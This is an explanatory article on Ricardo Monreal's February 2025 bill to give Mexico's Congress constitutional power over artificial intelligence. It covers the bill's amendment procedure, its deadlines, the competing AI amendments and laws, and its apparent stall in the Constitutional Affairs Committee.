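# Ricardo Monreal and AI legislation in Mexico's Chamber of Deputies since 2024

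## Monreal's post in the Chamber and how Congress gains a new power

Ricardo Monreal Ávila leads the governing party, Morena, in Mexico's Chamber of Deputies, the 500-seat lower house of Congress. A lawyer by training, he governed the state of Zacatecas from 1998 to 2004 and became leader of Morena's group in the Senate in 2018. On 27 August 2024, while he still held that Senate post, as Plaza de Armas reported, the party's incoming deputies chose him as their coordinator, the person who leads a party's group and negotiates its agenda and votes. Morena's national president, Mario Delgado, proposed him, and the deputies agreed by consensus, according to El Universal's *Ricardo Monreal será el coordinador de Morena en la Cámara de Diputados* (2024). On 29 August he also became president of the Political Coordination Board (Jucopo, from its Spanish name), where the coordinators of all the parties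 agree which matters the Chamber takes up. The new legislature opened on 1 September 2024, and Monreal still held both posts in late November 2026, when Zócalo's *Monreal niega omisión por retraso de convocatoria para elegir presidenta del INE* appeared.

From these posts he has promised several times that Congress will regulate artificial intelligence. In February 2025 he introduced a bill to add AI to the subjects on which the Constitution lets Congress legislate. In July 2026 he again announced AI regulation as a priority for the coming session (Vázquez, 2026, *Ricardo Monreal anuncia regulación de inteligencia artificial como prioridad legislativa*). How likely such an announcement is to lead to regulation depends on what a coordinator can get done and on how many other people must agree to change the Constitution.

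### What the two posts allow

The rules are in the Cámara de Diputados' (Chamber of Deputies') *Ley Orgánica del Congreso General de los Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, the statute that organises Congress. Under Article 27, a coordinator expresses the will of the group. He also has a voice and a vote in the Jucopo and in the conference that draws up the legislative calendar. Under Article 26, each group must file an agenda at the start of every ordinary session period, and groups with similar agendas may agree to form a majority. A coordinator's daily work is less formal, and Expansión's *Coordinadores parlamentarios; los personajes que moverán "hilos" en el Congreso* (2024) describes it as agreeing, negotiating and lobbying with all the parties.

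The presidency of the Jucopo normally rotates every year among the largest groups. But if one group holds an absolute majority by itself, its coordinator presides for the whole legislature, according to Article 31 as set out in the Cámara de Diputados' *Junta de Coordinación Política*. Morena had that majority in August 2024, so Monreal got the post for three years. On 3 September, the Cámara de Diputados' *Gaceta Parlamentaria* (2024) listed the other five members as the coordinators of two Morena allies, the Green Party and the Labour Party, and of three opposition parties, PAN, PRI and Movimiento Ciudadano.

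The board's first meeting, on 29 August, gives a fair idea of what its president can do. According to a bulletin of the Cámara de Diputados (2024), the coordinators scheduled two sessions for Sunday 1 September, the second to publicise the committee report on a constitutional reform of the judiciary, and set aside the following Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday for the debate. A majority leader can therefore bring a matter to the floor within days. But in this case the Jucopo was choosing the date for a text that other deputies had already finished, the committee report (*dictamen*) that a committee must approve before a bill normally reaches the full Chamber.

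The coordinator's power has limits. A separate presiding board, the Mesa Directiva, runs the sessions and draws up the agenda for each one, and its president routes each bill through the Chamber. The Organic Law bars coordinators from sitting on the board. None of the articles above lets a coordinator sign a report for a committee or vote in his deputies' place. With a majority behind him, he can put considerable pressure on a committee, but the committee still has to meet and approve a text.

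The same law provides one way around a slow committee. If a committee has not reported on a bill with "preferential" status within thirty days, the presiding board must put the bill on the agenda of the next session anyway. Monreal cannot use this for an AI amendment, because Article 71 of the Constitution lets only the President confer that status, and never on a constitutional amendment. The committee therefore faces only the ordinary deadline in Article 182 of the Chamber's rules, which gives it 45 days to resolve a matter but allows extensions.

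### How an amendment passes, and the vote of November 2024

Article 135 of the Constitution sets the thresholds for an amendment. A reform from Monreal's first months as coordinator illustrates the full amendment process. It abolished seven agencies, including the competition commission, the transparency institute and the Federal Telecommunications Institute (IFT), and moved most of their work into government ministries. The dates up to the Senate's committee stage come from the Senate committees' report on the reform, *Dictamen de las Comisiones Unidas de Puntos Constitucionales, y de Estudios Legislativos*.

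1. **Bill.** The president, a deputy, a senator or a state legislature introduces a text. Andrés Manuel López Obrador, then president, introduced this one in the Chamber on 5 February 2024.
2. **Committee report.** The presiding board sends the bill to the Constitutional Affairs Committee, which must approve a report. The referral came on 8 February.
3. **First chamber.** Two thirds of the deputies present must vote in favour. They did so on 20 November 2024.
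4. **Second chamber.** The Senate repeats the committee stage and the two-thirds vote. The Chamber sent its text over on 22 November, and the Senate's committees met to vote on their report on 27 November.
5. **States.** A majority of the legislatures of the 31 states and Mexico City must approve, which means 17 of 32.
6. **Declaration and publication.** Congress counts the approvals and declares the amendment adopted. During a recess the Permanent Commission, a smaller body of deputies and senators, does this instead. The text then goes into the official gazette, which printed this one on 20 December 2024.

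More than nine months passed between the referral and the deputies' vote, with an election and a change of legislature in between. The Senate's committees then took five days. The procedure doesn't explain that difference, so a long wait in committee reflects what the majority wants at the time more than how hard the steps are.

The vote itself was 347 in favour and 128 against, with no abstentions and 25 deputies absent. The threshold depends on attendance, so the sum starts from those present:

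347 + 128 = 475 present

475 × 2/3 = 316.67, so 317 votes needed

The reform received 347 votes, 30 more than it needed. If all 500 deputies had been present, it would have needed 334, and the margin would have been only 13.

The same day, the deputies voted on changes to the text proposed from the floor, including one by Monreal. His change gave the federal executive the task of fighting monopolies, through a competition authority that would also impose special rules on particular firms in telecommunications and broadcasting. This time the vote was 332 to 119, with 49 absent. With 451 deputies present, 301 votes were needed, so the margin was again comfortable. If all 500 had attended, 334 would have been needed, two more than the changes received. Some of the absent deputies were presumably supporters, so the risk was smaller than this suggests, but it shows why a coordinator has to care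 about attendance.

An absolute majority of the Chamber, 251 seats, is enough to pass an ordinary law, but a constitutional amendment needs two thirds, so a party with fewer seats than that needs allies. Monreal's change passed together with one on lithium and the state electricity company from Reginaldo Sandoval, coordinator of the allied Labour Party. Expansión put the governing majority at 73% of deputies and 67% of senators when the legislature began. In the Chamber that is about 365 seats, some thirty more than are needed when every deputy attends. In the 128-seat Senate it is about 86, exactly the number needed when every senator attends. An amendment that Monreal can pass easily in the Chamber may therefore depend on one or two votes in the Senate, which he no longer leads.

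Monreal seems to have regarded the states as reliable. Shortly before President Claudia Sheinbaum's trip to the G20 summit in November 2024, he told her that state deputies were part of the amending majority that would stand by her decisions, Plaza de Armas reported in *Vamos a defender sus decisiones, dice Monreal a Presidenta*.

### Why Article 73 matters

Mexico is a federation whose states are free and sovereign in their internal affairs, according to a research note from the Cámara de Diputados. Under Article 124 of the Constitution, the states keep any power not expressly given to federal authorities. Article 73 lists the powers of Congress, including mining, commerce and immigration. Section XVII of that article covers communications, information technology and telecommunications, including broadband and the internet. AI was not on the list when Monreal took up his post.

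The kind of law Congress can pass also varies from item to item on the list. A *federal law* governs a subject that belongs to the federation, and federal authorities apply it. A *general law* binds federal, state and municipal authorities and divides the tasks among them, and the states then pass their own laws within its limits. A federal AI law based on the commerce power would apply to a company that sells a face-recognition system, but it would have less authority over a municipal police force that uses the system. A general law could give that police force its own duties.

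The idea of writing AI into Article 73 predates Monreal's bill. In May 2024 Jesús Alberto Velázquez Flores, a deputy of the small left-wing PRD, proposed letting Congress pass AI laws that set out the bases on which the federation, the states and the municipalities would act. This wording is typical of a general law. The presiding board sent his bill to the Constitutional Affairs Committee, according to the Cámara de Diputados' *Piden facultar al Congreso de la Unión para expedir leyes sobre inteligencia artificial* (2024).

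Not everyone has thought Congress needs the amendment to regulate AI. *Ley que Regula el Uso de la Inteligencia Artificial* (Madero Muñoz, 2023), a bill Madero Muñoz introduced as a senator, proposed an ordinary statute based on Section X of Article 73, which includes commerce. Monreal's own Senate bill of February 2024 also proposed a federal law without a constitutional change. The case for amending is partly about uniformity. Morena's deputies have since presented the change as the way to a single national framework, as Riviera Maya News reported in *Morena Unveils Constitutional Reform to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, and they warn that the alternative is 32 separate state regimes. Without the amendment, someone could also challenge a broad AI statute in court on the ground that parts of it belong to the states.

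Both positions are partly right. Congress can already regulate AI where it touches a subject on the list, such as commerce, labour or telecommunications. But it lacks a secure basis for one law that covers every use and divides the work with the states and municipalities. The amendment therefore matters much more for a general law than for narrower rules.

### What Monreal had said about AI before February 2025

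Monreal's interest in AI legislation goes back to his time in the Senate. At a press conference in Nuevo León, apparently in mid-2022, he said that the Senate planned to approve a package of information-technology bills during the recess. Vocero reported that the package was to cover digital justice and working from home, among other things. Monreal said Congress also had to legislate on AI, cybersecurity, digital platforms and robotics, but gave no text or date for an AI law.

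A text followed on 27 February 2024, when he presented a bill for a "Federal Law Regulating Artificial Intelligence". (*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes a Mexican bill with the same main features but puts its introduction in April.) It was an ambitious piece of regulation. Athié Cervantes, Buerón Valenzuela and colleagues (2024), in *Bill to regulate artificial intelligence in Mexico*, a note from a law firm to its clients, listed the main points:

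- The law would sort AI systems into unacceptable, high and low risk, much as the European Union's rules do.
- Providers would need authorisation from the IFT before offering a system in Mexico, even free of charge.
- Foreign providers would fall under the law if they served Mexico or if people there used their systems' output.
- Fines could reach 10% of a company's annual income.

The bill would also have required developers of large language models to get rights holders' consent before training on their material. If the two sides could not agree within 90 days, the developer could have asked the IFT to intervene, and the institute would have had 120 days to decide. These details come from an entry in the Digital Policy Alert database, *Introduced Federal Law Regulating Artificial Intelligence including copyright protection regulation*, which dates the bill one day later and lists it as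 under deliberation.

Monreal's Senate bill, which did not become law, would have had the IFT license AI systems, collect the authorisations and settle copyright disputes. The reform of November 2024, which Monreal voted for as coordinator and amended from the floor, abolished seven agencies, including the IFT. Reviving the bill in the Chamber would therefore have required a new regulator.

There is no known public commitment by Monreal to legislate on AI from his first five months as coordinator, between September 2024 and January 2025. He may well have mentioned the subject in passing, and the agendas that Morena had to file for each session period could include such a mention, but he made no prominent pledge with a date attached. The Chamber held a lecture on AI and higher education in November 2024, where a different Morena deputy, Juan Guillermo Rendón Gómez, spoke about the need for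 young people to prepare for the technology (Cámara de Diputados, 2024).

The plans Monreal did set out mostly concerned other people's bills. In November he promised Sheinbaum that the majority would back all her initiatives. MVS's *Agenda parlamentaria para 2025 viene cargada, anticipa Monreal* (2024), published on 19 December, reported that he counted 14 of López Obrador's 18 constitutional reforms as approved and estimated that Congress still had to pass between 40 and 50 secondary laws, the ordinary statutes that put such reforms into practice. A few days later he went over the 2025 agenda with the president at the National Palace, according to La Jornada's *Revisa Sheinbaum con Monreal agenda legislativa para 2025* (2024). In early January 2025 he promised a year of legislation guided by the national interest, while Sheinbaum announced about 20 initiatives of her own, according to Echeverría's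 *Afirma Monreal que la productividad legislativa en 2025 será en razón del interés nacional* (2025).

The president's agenda filled most of that crowded calendar. About six weeks later, on 19 February, Monreal introduced his own bill. The Cámara de Diputados' *Análisis Técnico Preliminar* (2025) describes the bill's purpose as including the words "artificial intelligence" among the powers of Congress.

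## The February 2025 bill to let Congress legislate on AI

Section XVII of Article 73 lets Congress make laws on general means of communication, information and communication technologies, broadcasting, telecommunications (including broadband and the internet), the post, and the use of waters under federal jurisdiction. Monreal's bill changes the section only by adding *inteligencia artificial* after information and communication technologies.

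The bill was on the agenda for 19 February 2025, but deputies did not take it up that day. Diario de los Debates' *Iniciativas con proyecto de decreto y proposiciones con punto de acuerdo* (2025), the Chamber's official record, prints it among fourteen such bills. The president of the presiding board, Sergio Gutiérrez Luna, sent it straight to the Constitutional Affairs Committee, so Monreal made his case in writing, in the explanatory statement before the bill's text.

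Legal staff at the Cámara de Diputados found the bill broadly in order but advised checking it against the current structure of Article 73. Monreal's draft lists the sections it would keep only up to XXXI. It omits Section XXXII, which lets Congress pass any laws it needs to carry out its other powers, but a committee could easily add it to the list.

### The deadlines

Three transitory articles, the closing provisions that set a decree's start date and the deadlines for later laws, make up the rest of the text:

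- The amendment takes effect the day after its publication in the official gazette.
- Congress then has up to 90 calendar days to harmonise the existing laws on the subject.
- Congress has up to 180 calendar days, counted from the same date, to pass a General Law on the Use of Artificial Intelligence.

Suppose the gazette had printed the amendment on 30 April 2025, so that it took effect on 1 May:

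1 May + 90 days = 30 July 2025

1 May + 180 days = 28 October 2025

Both periods start on the same day, so Congress would have had to adapt its existing laws three months before the deadline for the general law, which would contain the main rules. It is unclear how those existing laws would have needed to change, since the two words added to Section XVII don't require anything of other statutes. Congress is normally in recess from May to August, so in this example the whole 90 days would have passed without an ordinary session, and deputies and senators would have had about eight weeks of ordinary sittings to finish the general law. The decree sets no consequence for missing either deadline.

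### Monreal's reasons

Monreal begins by arguing that AI is already changing the economy, culture and politics, and that Mexico can't stand aside while other countries decide how to govern it. He cites the UN General Assembly's resolution of 21 March 2024 on safe and trustworthy AI, which more than 120 countries backed. He also cites an OECD count of more than 60 countries with a national AI strategy or policy by June 2020, a figure more than four years old when he filed the bill.

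Monreal writes more about benefits than risks. In the statement, he cites an estimate by the consultancy PwC that AI could add up to $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, or 14% of global output, with up to $1 trillion of additional output in Latin America. He expects more accurate diagnoses, teaching that adapts to each pupil, better-run supply chains and more efficient public services. He also reports a 965% rise in the use of AI in 362 Mexican companies. His source is a Forbes México article whose headline is about the number of companies using AI, so 362 is probably the total number of such companies, not a group whose use rose tenfold.

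Monreal spends a few lines on the risks of AI, listing discrimination by algorithms, job losses, and threats to privacy and security. He later adds dependence on foreign technology, which he wants Mexico to reduce by developing its own. He gives no example of harm that AI has already done in Mexico.

His foreign models are the European Union, the United States and China. For the EU, he describes a declaration on cooperation that its members signed in 2018 and the European Commission's 2021 proposal to regulate AI systems according to the risk they pose to safety and fundamental rights. He doesn't mention that the EU had since adopted the regulation, the only comprehensive, binding AI law among his models, or that it had been in force since August 2024. For the United States, he cites the White House's 2022 "AI Bill of Rights", a set of nonbinding principles, and for China, a development plan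 called "Intelligent China 2030". The EU regulation is also a poor precedent for his timetable, because it took more than three years to go from the Commission's proposal to entry into force, and Monreal was giving Congress 180 days.

The legal part of the statement is more careful. Monreal draws on Articles 14 and 16 of the Constitution for the principle of legality, under which an authority may do only what the law already empowers it to do. He then reviews the three items in Article 73 that come closest to AI.

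- Section X covers commerce, so in his view it reaches only the buying and selling of AI.
- Section XVII reaches AI as an information technology, but he considers AI broader than that.
- Section XXIX-F covers science, technology and innovation. Monreal reads it as mainly about investment, technology transfer and research, and as tied to the national science and innovation system.

He concludes that an AI law without an amendment would invite court challenges and that judges could strike it down.

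Four footnotes to this part cite sources that the drafters consulted between 5 and 7 August 2024. Work on the legal argument apparently began about six months before Monreal filed the bill, while he still led Morena's senators. Seeking an amendment was also a change from his Senate bill, which had not proposed one.

The statement also promises an open dialogue with specialists and the public. It names the federal science ministry and the Digital Transformation and Telecommunications Agency as channels for proposals on the general law. The decree includes none of this, so Congress could have met both deadlines without consulting anyone.

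### What the bill leaves out

The decree does not define AI, place duties on companies or public bodies, create a regulator or set penalties. Monreal's Senate bill had covered duties, a regulator and fines, but the February 2025 bill would have left all of that to the general law. Eduardo Gaona, a Movimiento Ciudadano (MC) deputy, later filed a very similar amendment. In Gaceta Parlamentaria's *Anexo II-6* (2026), he explains that his reform creates no immediate regulatory obligations and only gives Congress the basis to legislate.

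A short text is normal for this part of the Constitution. Section XVII doesn't define broadcasting or telecommunications either, and every correction to a constitutional definition of AI would need another amendment. The drawback is that the reach of the new power would depend on whoever wrote the general law and, after that, on the courts.

The bill's explanatory statement describes AI as a branch of computing that builds systems able to do tasks that normally require human intelligence. Monreal's source for this description is a web page of the Spanish oil company Repsol. A court might consult the statement to interpret the amendment, but the description would not be part of the Constitution.

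Section XVII would have let Congress legislate on AI without qualification, while the transitory article only required a law on its *use*. Congress could also have regulated how companies develop and train models, but it would not have needed to do so to meet its deadline.

### Does Congress need an amendment?

Section XVII already covers information technology, and at least one deputy had argued that this includes AI. Loyola (2023), in *Ley de Regulación Ética de la Inteligencia Artificial y la Robótica*, a bill from the opposition party PAN, reasoned that AI is an information technology because it uses algorithms and mathematical models to process large amounts of data. On that view, Congress can pass an AI law without first amending the constitution.

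Monreal replies that information technology creates, stores and transmits information, whereas AI systems analyse it, make decisions and act on their own. This distinction is not very convincing as a matter of definition. He quotes a description of information technology that includes software and hardware, and he calls AI a branch of computing. A language model is software that runs on hardware, so it seems to fit that description.

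His argument is stronger if the question is what an AI law would regulate. For example, a rule that a doctor at a state hospital must check every diagnosis an AI system proposes would concern software, but also medical care and how a state runs its hospitals. A state government could argue that Congress may not settle such matters through a power over information technology. Section XXXII wouldn't remove the doubt, because it helps Congress carry out powers that the Constitution grants elsewhere. The statement names two types of legal challenge. In an *acción de inconstitucionalidad*, certain public bodies or a minority of legislators ask the Supreme Court to annul a law. In an *amparo*, someone sues on the grounds that a law or an official act violates their rights.

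Flores Alcántara's opinion column *IA, Constitución y jurisprudencia en México* (2026) supports Monreal's position on a general AI law. She notes that, as of June 2026, Article 73 still gave Congress no express power to pass such a law. Like Morena's deputies, she warns that the states could fill the gap with incompatible laws. Her argument does not extend to narrower federal laws.

Many legislators didn't wait for the amendment. On 30 April 2025, ten weeks after Monreal filed his bill, deputies from his own group, led by Gabriela Jiménez Godoy, introduced a Federal Law for the Ethical, Sovereign and Inclusive Development of AI (Gaceta Parlamentaria, 2025). In the Senate, *Ley General para el Uso y Control de la Inteligencia Artificial* (Guerra Mena, 2025) went further by proposing a general law while Article 73 still did not mention AI. Filing a bill takes little effort, so these bills are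 weak evidence about what the Constitution allows, but they do suggest that Morena's deputies had not agreed that the amendment had to come first. Jiménez Godoy later came to support amending the Constitution, and in August 2026 she was promoting an amendment of her own, Riviera Maya News reported.

### Would Section XVII support a general law?

Monreal's placement of his two words in Section XVII creates a separate difficulty, because the section's other subjects, such as broadcasting, telecommunications and the post, belong to the federation. The Constitution is often explicit when it has Congress divide a task among levels of government. Section XXIX-Z, on civic justice, empowers Congress to issue "the general law" with the principles that each level of government must follow within its own powers. Section XXIX-F, which Monreal quotes in full, refers to general bases for coordination between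 the federation, the states and the municipalities.

Section XVII has no such wording, and Monreal didn't add any. On a strict reading, his amendment would have made AI a federal subject like broadcasting. Congress could then have passed a federal AI law, and the states would have lost the power to legislate on AI that Article 124 now leaves them. But the section would have given Congress no explicit basis for assigning duties to states and municipalities, as a general law does.

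The decree itself provides the best reply, because Section XVII uses the word "laws" without specifying the kind, and a transitory article expressly requires a general law. Congress and the state legislatures would have approved both provisions together, by the same majorities, so a judge reading them together would have trouble concluding that the legislators wanted only a federal law.

That would probably be enough to defend the first general law. It would help less in later disputes over how powers are divided between levels of government, because the transitory article doesn't mention states or municipalities. It is also somewhat unclear what would happen if Congress replaced the law ten years later, long after carrying out the article's order. A short phrase in Section XVII would have settled both points, and several of the rival bills included one.

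### The rival wordings

The earliest competing proposal, the PRD bill of May 2024, named every level of government in its clause, according to a Chamber of Deputies bulletin. Other amendments were submitted steadily from April 2025. The table compares Monreal's wording with that of the other proposals the Chamber or the Permanent Commission received up to March 2026.

| Sponsor and date | Place in Article 73 | Power for Congress | Laws to follow |
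|---|---|---|---|
| Monreal (Morena), 19 Feb 2025 | Section XVII, after information and communication technologies | AI | Harmonise laws in 90 days; General Law on the Use of AI in 180 |
| PAN, 29 Apr 2025 and again 20 Nov 2025 | Section XVII, after the internet | AI | Amend laws, and pass new ones if needed, in 180 days |
| Herrera Ruiz (Morena), 30 Apr 2025 | New section | *General laws* on emerging and disruptive technologies and AI | No deadline |
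| Reyes de la Torre (MC), 23 Jul 2025 | New section | Laws on the development, use and regulation of AI, to protect rights and welfare | General AI Law in 180 days, with outside participation |
| Ávila Villegas and deputies of five parties, 6 Aug 2025 | Section XVII, plus eight other articles of the Constitution | Development and use of AI | Adapt laws within one year |
| Ortega Pacheco (MC), 26 Nov 2025 | Same as Monreal | AI | General AI Law in 180 days |
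| García Romero (Morena), published 17 Dec 2025, presented 7 Jan 2026 | New section | AI laws to regulate private developers' training systems | General AI Law in 90 days; states adapt their constitutions in 180 |
| Nuevo León legislature, 3 Mar 2026 | Section XXI | *General laws* on AI and its applications, and on cybersecurity | No deadline |
| Gaona (MC), 10 Mar 2026 | Section XVII, inside the phrase on information and communication technologies | AI | AI legislation in 180 days, following set principles |

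Most of the bills that use Section XVII differ from Monreal's in small ways, but word order can matter, and his placement of AI is cleaner than PAN's or Gaona's. PAN's April text, according to the Cámara de Diputados, puts AI right after "including broadband and internet", so a reader could take it for a branch of telecommunications. Two PAN deputies filed the text again in November with the same order, according to the Cámara de Diputados. In the Senate, Sanmiguel Sánchez of PAN proposed changing the same section in *Proyecto de decreto que reforma la fracción XVII del artículo 73*. Gaona's version splits an existing phrase, which then reads "information technologies, Artificial Intelligence and communication".

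Ivonne Ortega Pacheco, who leads MC's deputies, used Monreal's exact wording in her bill. The Cámara de Diputados's chart for the bill wrongly includes AI in the column for the current text, which could mislead anyone checking the law. Article 73 of the Constitution did not mention AI in November 2025, and the chart for PAN's bill from six days earlier shows the text correctly.

Two of the rival proposals handle the general-law problem better than Monreal's text. Gilberto Herrera Ruiz, a deputy from his own party, proposed an express power to pass general laws on AI and other emerging technologies, in a clause that included principles such as safety, transparency and respect for human rights, according to the Cámara de Diputados. The Nuevo León legislature also used the words "general laws", but put them in Section XXI, which otherwise deals with criminal law. That placement is untidy but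 wouldn't weaken the power, as the Cámara de Diputados presents it. Neither proposal set a deadline, so Congress could have gained the power and left it unused.

Only Irais Reyes de la Torre's July bill writes consultation into the decree. According to the Cámara de Diputados, it would have required Congress to ensure that universities, industry and civil society took part in drafting the general law, much as Monreal had promised in his statement. Rafaela García Romero's clause is too narrow, while Monreal's is too broad. As the Cámara de Diputados describes it, her clause covers only the training systems of private parties whose models generate digital information for government agencies and the public. A ministry that trained its own model would seem to fall outside it. Yet her transitory articles require a full general law within 90 days, half the time Monreal allowed.

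The most ambitious text is the August 2025 bill from Eruviel Ávila of the Green Party and deputies from Morena, the Labour Party, MC and PRI. According to the Cámara de Diputados, it would have changed nine articles of the Constitution. It would have banned discrimination that arises from AI, added AI to the technologies to which the state must guarantee access, and let the police use AI to investigate crimes if they followed an ethical and human-rights approach. It also defined AI, which Monreal's bill did not, as a machine-based system that processes inputs to produce predictions, recommendations, content or decisions, towards objectives that people have set. The committee therefore had far more to debate than in Monreal's bill, which added two words to a list. But there was little left to dispute about whether Congress should have the power to legislate on AI, because deputies from all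 six parties in the Chamber had by then signed a proposal to grant it, counting PAN's April bill.

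## Forums, competing AI laws and the bill's fate in committee in 2025

Deputies held or joined several events on AI between late 2024 and the end of 2025. Monreal had promised dialogue, but there is no sign that he organised or spoke at any of these events, and none seems to have produced a draft law.

### The forums and working tables

The earliest event was a November 2024 lecture on AI and higher education, which was closer to a training session than to a consultation. The Chamber's training unit organised it, and César Villegas Delgado, a legal academic from the University of Seville, gave it, according to the Cámara de Diputados' *Imparten en San Lázaro conferencia sobre el impacto de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2024).

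On 18 February 2025, the day before Monreal filed his bill, Vorágine (2025) reported in a headline that legislators were preparing an AI law with experts, universities and researchers. The headline gave the date 10 April, but it is unclear whether anything took place that day. On 30 April, a group of Morena and Green Party deputies filed a complete AI law. The timing is consistent with the headline, but no known document connects the two.

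Later that February, deputies met officials of the industrial property institute to discuss culture, regional textiles and other topics. According to the Cámara de Diputados (2025), Melva Carrasco Godínez of Morena called at the meeting for AI regulation in every field because nobody had yet been able to impose penalties.

The closest thing to a real consultation was a series of roundtables in the summer. Vocero's *México avanza hacia ley de inteligencia artificial* (2025) reported on 8 August that deputies and senators had invited Mexican and foreign specialists to discuss biased algorithms, cybersecurity, surveillance, and the effects of AI on jobs, schools, health care and the courts. The specialists asked for a preventive law with continuous supervision. The legislators wanted one that could keep up with the technology but still set clear limits on the misuse of data and algorithms. Several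 civil-society organisations asked to take part.

Vocero added that a final committee report would follow before the end of the ordinary session, presumably the one from September to December, since Congress was then in recess. It did not name the organisers or the bill under discussion, so the promise is hard to connect to any particular text, and no AI law followed that autumn.

In October the PRI deputy Marcela Guerra Castillo reported that she had been invited to a forum on digital governance and AI, whose organisers offered to pay for her flights and accommodation. Guerra Castillo (2025) describes the trip as parliamentary diplomacy and a chance to contribute to regional policy.

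The Senate had an AI committee, chaired by Rolando Zapata Bello of the PRI. Vocero reported that in the legislature's second year, which began in September 2025, the committee planned to settle the constitutional basis and then move on to a general law. Yeidckol Polevnsky, a Labour Party senator, wanted work on that law to start before each state wrote its own. Monreal had also proposed settling the constitutional basis before moving on to a general law, so the committee was a natural ally, but it could not act on his bill until the deputies had passed it.

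The Chamber still had no agreed text in April 2026, when Aguilar Gil asked the board that Monreal chairs to set up a special committee to design one (*Con punto de acuerdo, para exhortar a la Junta de Coordinación Política*, 2026).

### Two complete AI laws

Two bills in the Chamber would have regulated AI directly, without waiting for the amendment.

| | Jiménez Godoy and others, 30 April 2025 | Bautista Villegas, 17 September 2025 |
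|---|---|---|
| Type | Federal law, 145 articles | General law, 41 articles |
| Who must comply | Anyone who develops, sells, uses or interacts with AI that operates in Mexico, affects Mexicans, uses Mexican infrastructure or has legal effects there | Anyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses AI in Mexico |
| Risk levels | Minimal, limited, high, prohibited | Green (low), yellow (moderate), red (high), with a separate list of banned uses |
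| Oversight | An advisory council, an audit platform and existing authorities | A new regulator inside the federal digital agency |
| Fines | From 50 to more than 100,000 official units, with no ceiling | 1% to 15% of annual income, or of the gains from the infringement |
| Start | 90 days after publication | The day after publication |

Thirty-two deputies from Morena and the Green Party, but not Monreal, signed the April bill, printed in Gaceta Parlamentaria (2025). The signatories included Sergio Gutiérrez Luna, who had sent Monreal's bill to committee ten weeks earlier, and Eruviel Ávila, who filed his own, much longer amendment in August. Their explanatory statement cites the constitutional framework in force but does not identify the item of Article 73 that would let Congress pass the law. This omission matters because state and municipal authorities, as well as federal ones, would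 have applied the "federal" law, much as they do a general law.

Most of the bill's duties concern high-risk systems, such as those used in health care, courts, schools, policing and hiring. Before using one, an operator would have had to assess its likely effects on people, obtain an evaluation from a new National Algorithmic Audit Platform and enter the system in a public register. A person would have had to supervise any automated decision that could affect fundamental rights. The operator would also have had to keep logs for at least five years and report incidents within 72 hours. If the system caused harm, the victim would not have needed to prove intent or negligence.

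The prohibited group includes subliminal manipulation, coercive social scoring and mass biometric surveillance of public places without a judge's authorisation. Article 88 also bans "black boxes", systems whose decisions nobody can explain or audit. Read literally, the ban could cover most large language models, because their developers can't yet fully explain how a model reaches a given answer. Yet the bill lists informational chatbots as limited-risk systems, which need little more than a notice to users and basic safeguards.

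Enforcement looks weak for such an ambitious text. The National AI Council would have issued nonbinding opinions, met at least twice a year and had mostly unpaid members. The power to punish would have stayed with existing authorities, each in its own field. The bill sets fines in UMA, the official unit that Mexican laws use for this purpose, which was worth 113.14 pesos a day in 2025:

100,000 × 113.14 = about 11.3 million pesos

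Only "very serious" infringements could have cost more than that. Authorities could also have suspended a system or barred its operator from public AI contracts for up to five years. But the register would have taken a long time to fill. The law would have taken effect after 90 days, the government then had 180 days to write the regulations, the register had to open within another 240, and operators had 180 more to sign up:

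90 + 180 + 240 + 180 = 690 days

The text also needed editing, because Articles 68 and 69, on assessing AI systems for children and warning about harmful ones, largely repeat Articles 66 and 67.

Óscar Bautista Villegas, a Green Party deputy, disagreed with Monreal that an AI law needs a constitutional amendment first. In his bill, printed in Gaceta Parlamentaria (2025), he argues that Section XVII already lets Congress legislate on AI, because AI runs on the networks and information technologies that the section covers. He also cites a Supreme Court ruling that, in his summary, interprets the section broadly so that Congress can regulate new technologies without constant amendments. If the summary is accurate, it seriously weakens Monreal's case. However, Bautista's citation is incomplete, and he repeats his summary instead of giving the court's reasoning. Even a broad reading of "information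 technologies" would not show that Congress may assign duties to states and municipalities.

His red category covers biometric identification, essential infrastructure, decisions about education and jobs, access to essential services, and policing, migration and justice. These systems would have needed audits, tests in a controlled setting and certification before use. The maximum fine would have been 15% of annual income, compared with 10% in Monreal's 2024 Senate bill. Companies would also have had to retrain workers affected by AI.

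Bautista proposed a single regulator with the power to impose sanctions, which the April bill lacked. Article 4 of his proposal puts the regulator inside the Digital Transformation and Telecommunications Agency, but the explanatory statement describes an authority attached to the anti-corruption ministry. The law would have applied from the day after publication, while the agency would have had 180 days to create the regulator, so for up to six months companies could have been required to register with a regulator that did not yet exist.

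Neither bill had become law by August 2026, when the new constitutional proposal from Morena's deputies still described a federal standard as pending, according to Riviera Maya News.

### Monreal's bill in the Constitutional Affairs Committee

The Constitutional Affairs Committee's ordinary 45-day period for considering Monreal's bill ended in April 2025, and there is no known vote on the bill that month or later that year.

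On 27 August the committee asked for a longer extension on a batch of bills with deadlines in September, October and November, according to Gaceta Parlamentaria (2025). It had already extended the deadlines for these bills. Monreal's bill may have been in the batch, but this is unconfirmed.

The committee could also have merged his bill with the six other AI amendments that deputies had filed by the end of November 2025. A single report on most of them would have been fairly easy to write, although Ávila's much broader bill would have complicated it, but no such report is known. PAN's deputies filed their amendment a second time on 20 November, which suggests they did not expect the committee to approve the first one soon.

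The bill was therefore probably still pending at the end of 2025, 315 days after Monreal filed it. There is no known decision to reject or shelve it.

### How the extortion amendment moved faster

The same committee could work quickly. On 10 July 2025 President Sheinbaum sent Congress an amendment that would let it pass a general law on extortion. The amendment was as short as Monreal's and added one word, *extorsión*, to a list in Section XXI of Article 73. The date comes from the Senado de la República's *Dictamen de las Comisiones Unidas de Puntos Constitucionales; de Seguridad Pública*.

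| Step | Extortion amendment | Monreal's AI amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to the committee | 10 July 2025 | 19 February 2025 |
| Committee vote | 5 August 2025, 37 to 0 | None known in 2025 |
| Vote of the full Chamber | 9 September 2025, 474 to 0 | None in 2025 |
| Sent to the Senate's committees | 10 September 2025 | Not reached |

The committee approved the extortion amendment on 5 August, 26 days after receiving it. By then Monreal's bill had been pending for 167 days. Congress was in recess at the time, so the committee did not need an ordinary session to act. The full Chamber voted on the amendment in the second week of the next ordinary session.

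Sheinbaum's case was also easier to make. The Senado de la República quotes her as saying that recorded extortions averaged 29.77 a day in January 2025, up from 18.89 in 2018. Prison terms for extortion were one to three years in Oaxaca and five to thirty in Chihuahua. Monreal had cited no harm AI had done in Mexico. Section XXI already used the words "general laws", so her one-word change left no doubt about the kind of law Congress could pass, unlike Monreal's addition to Section XVII.

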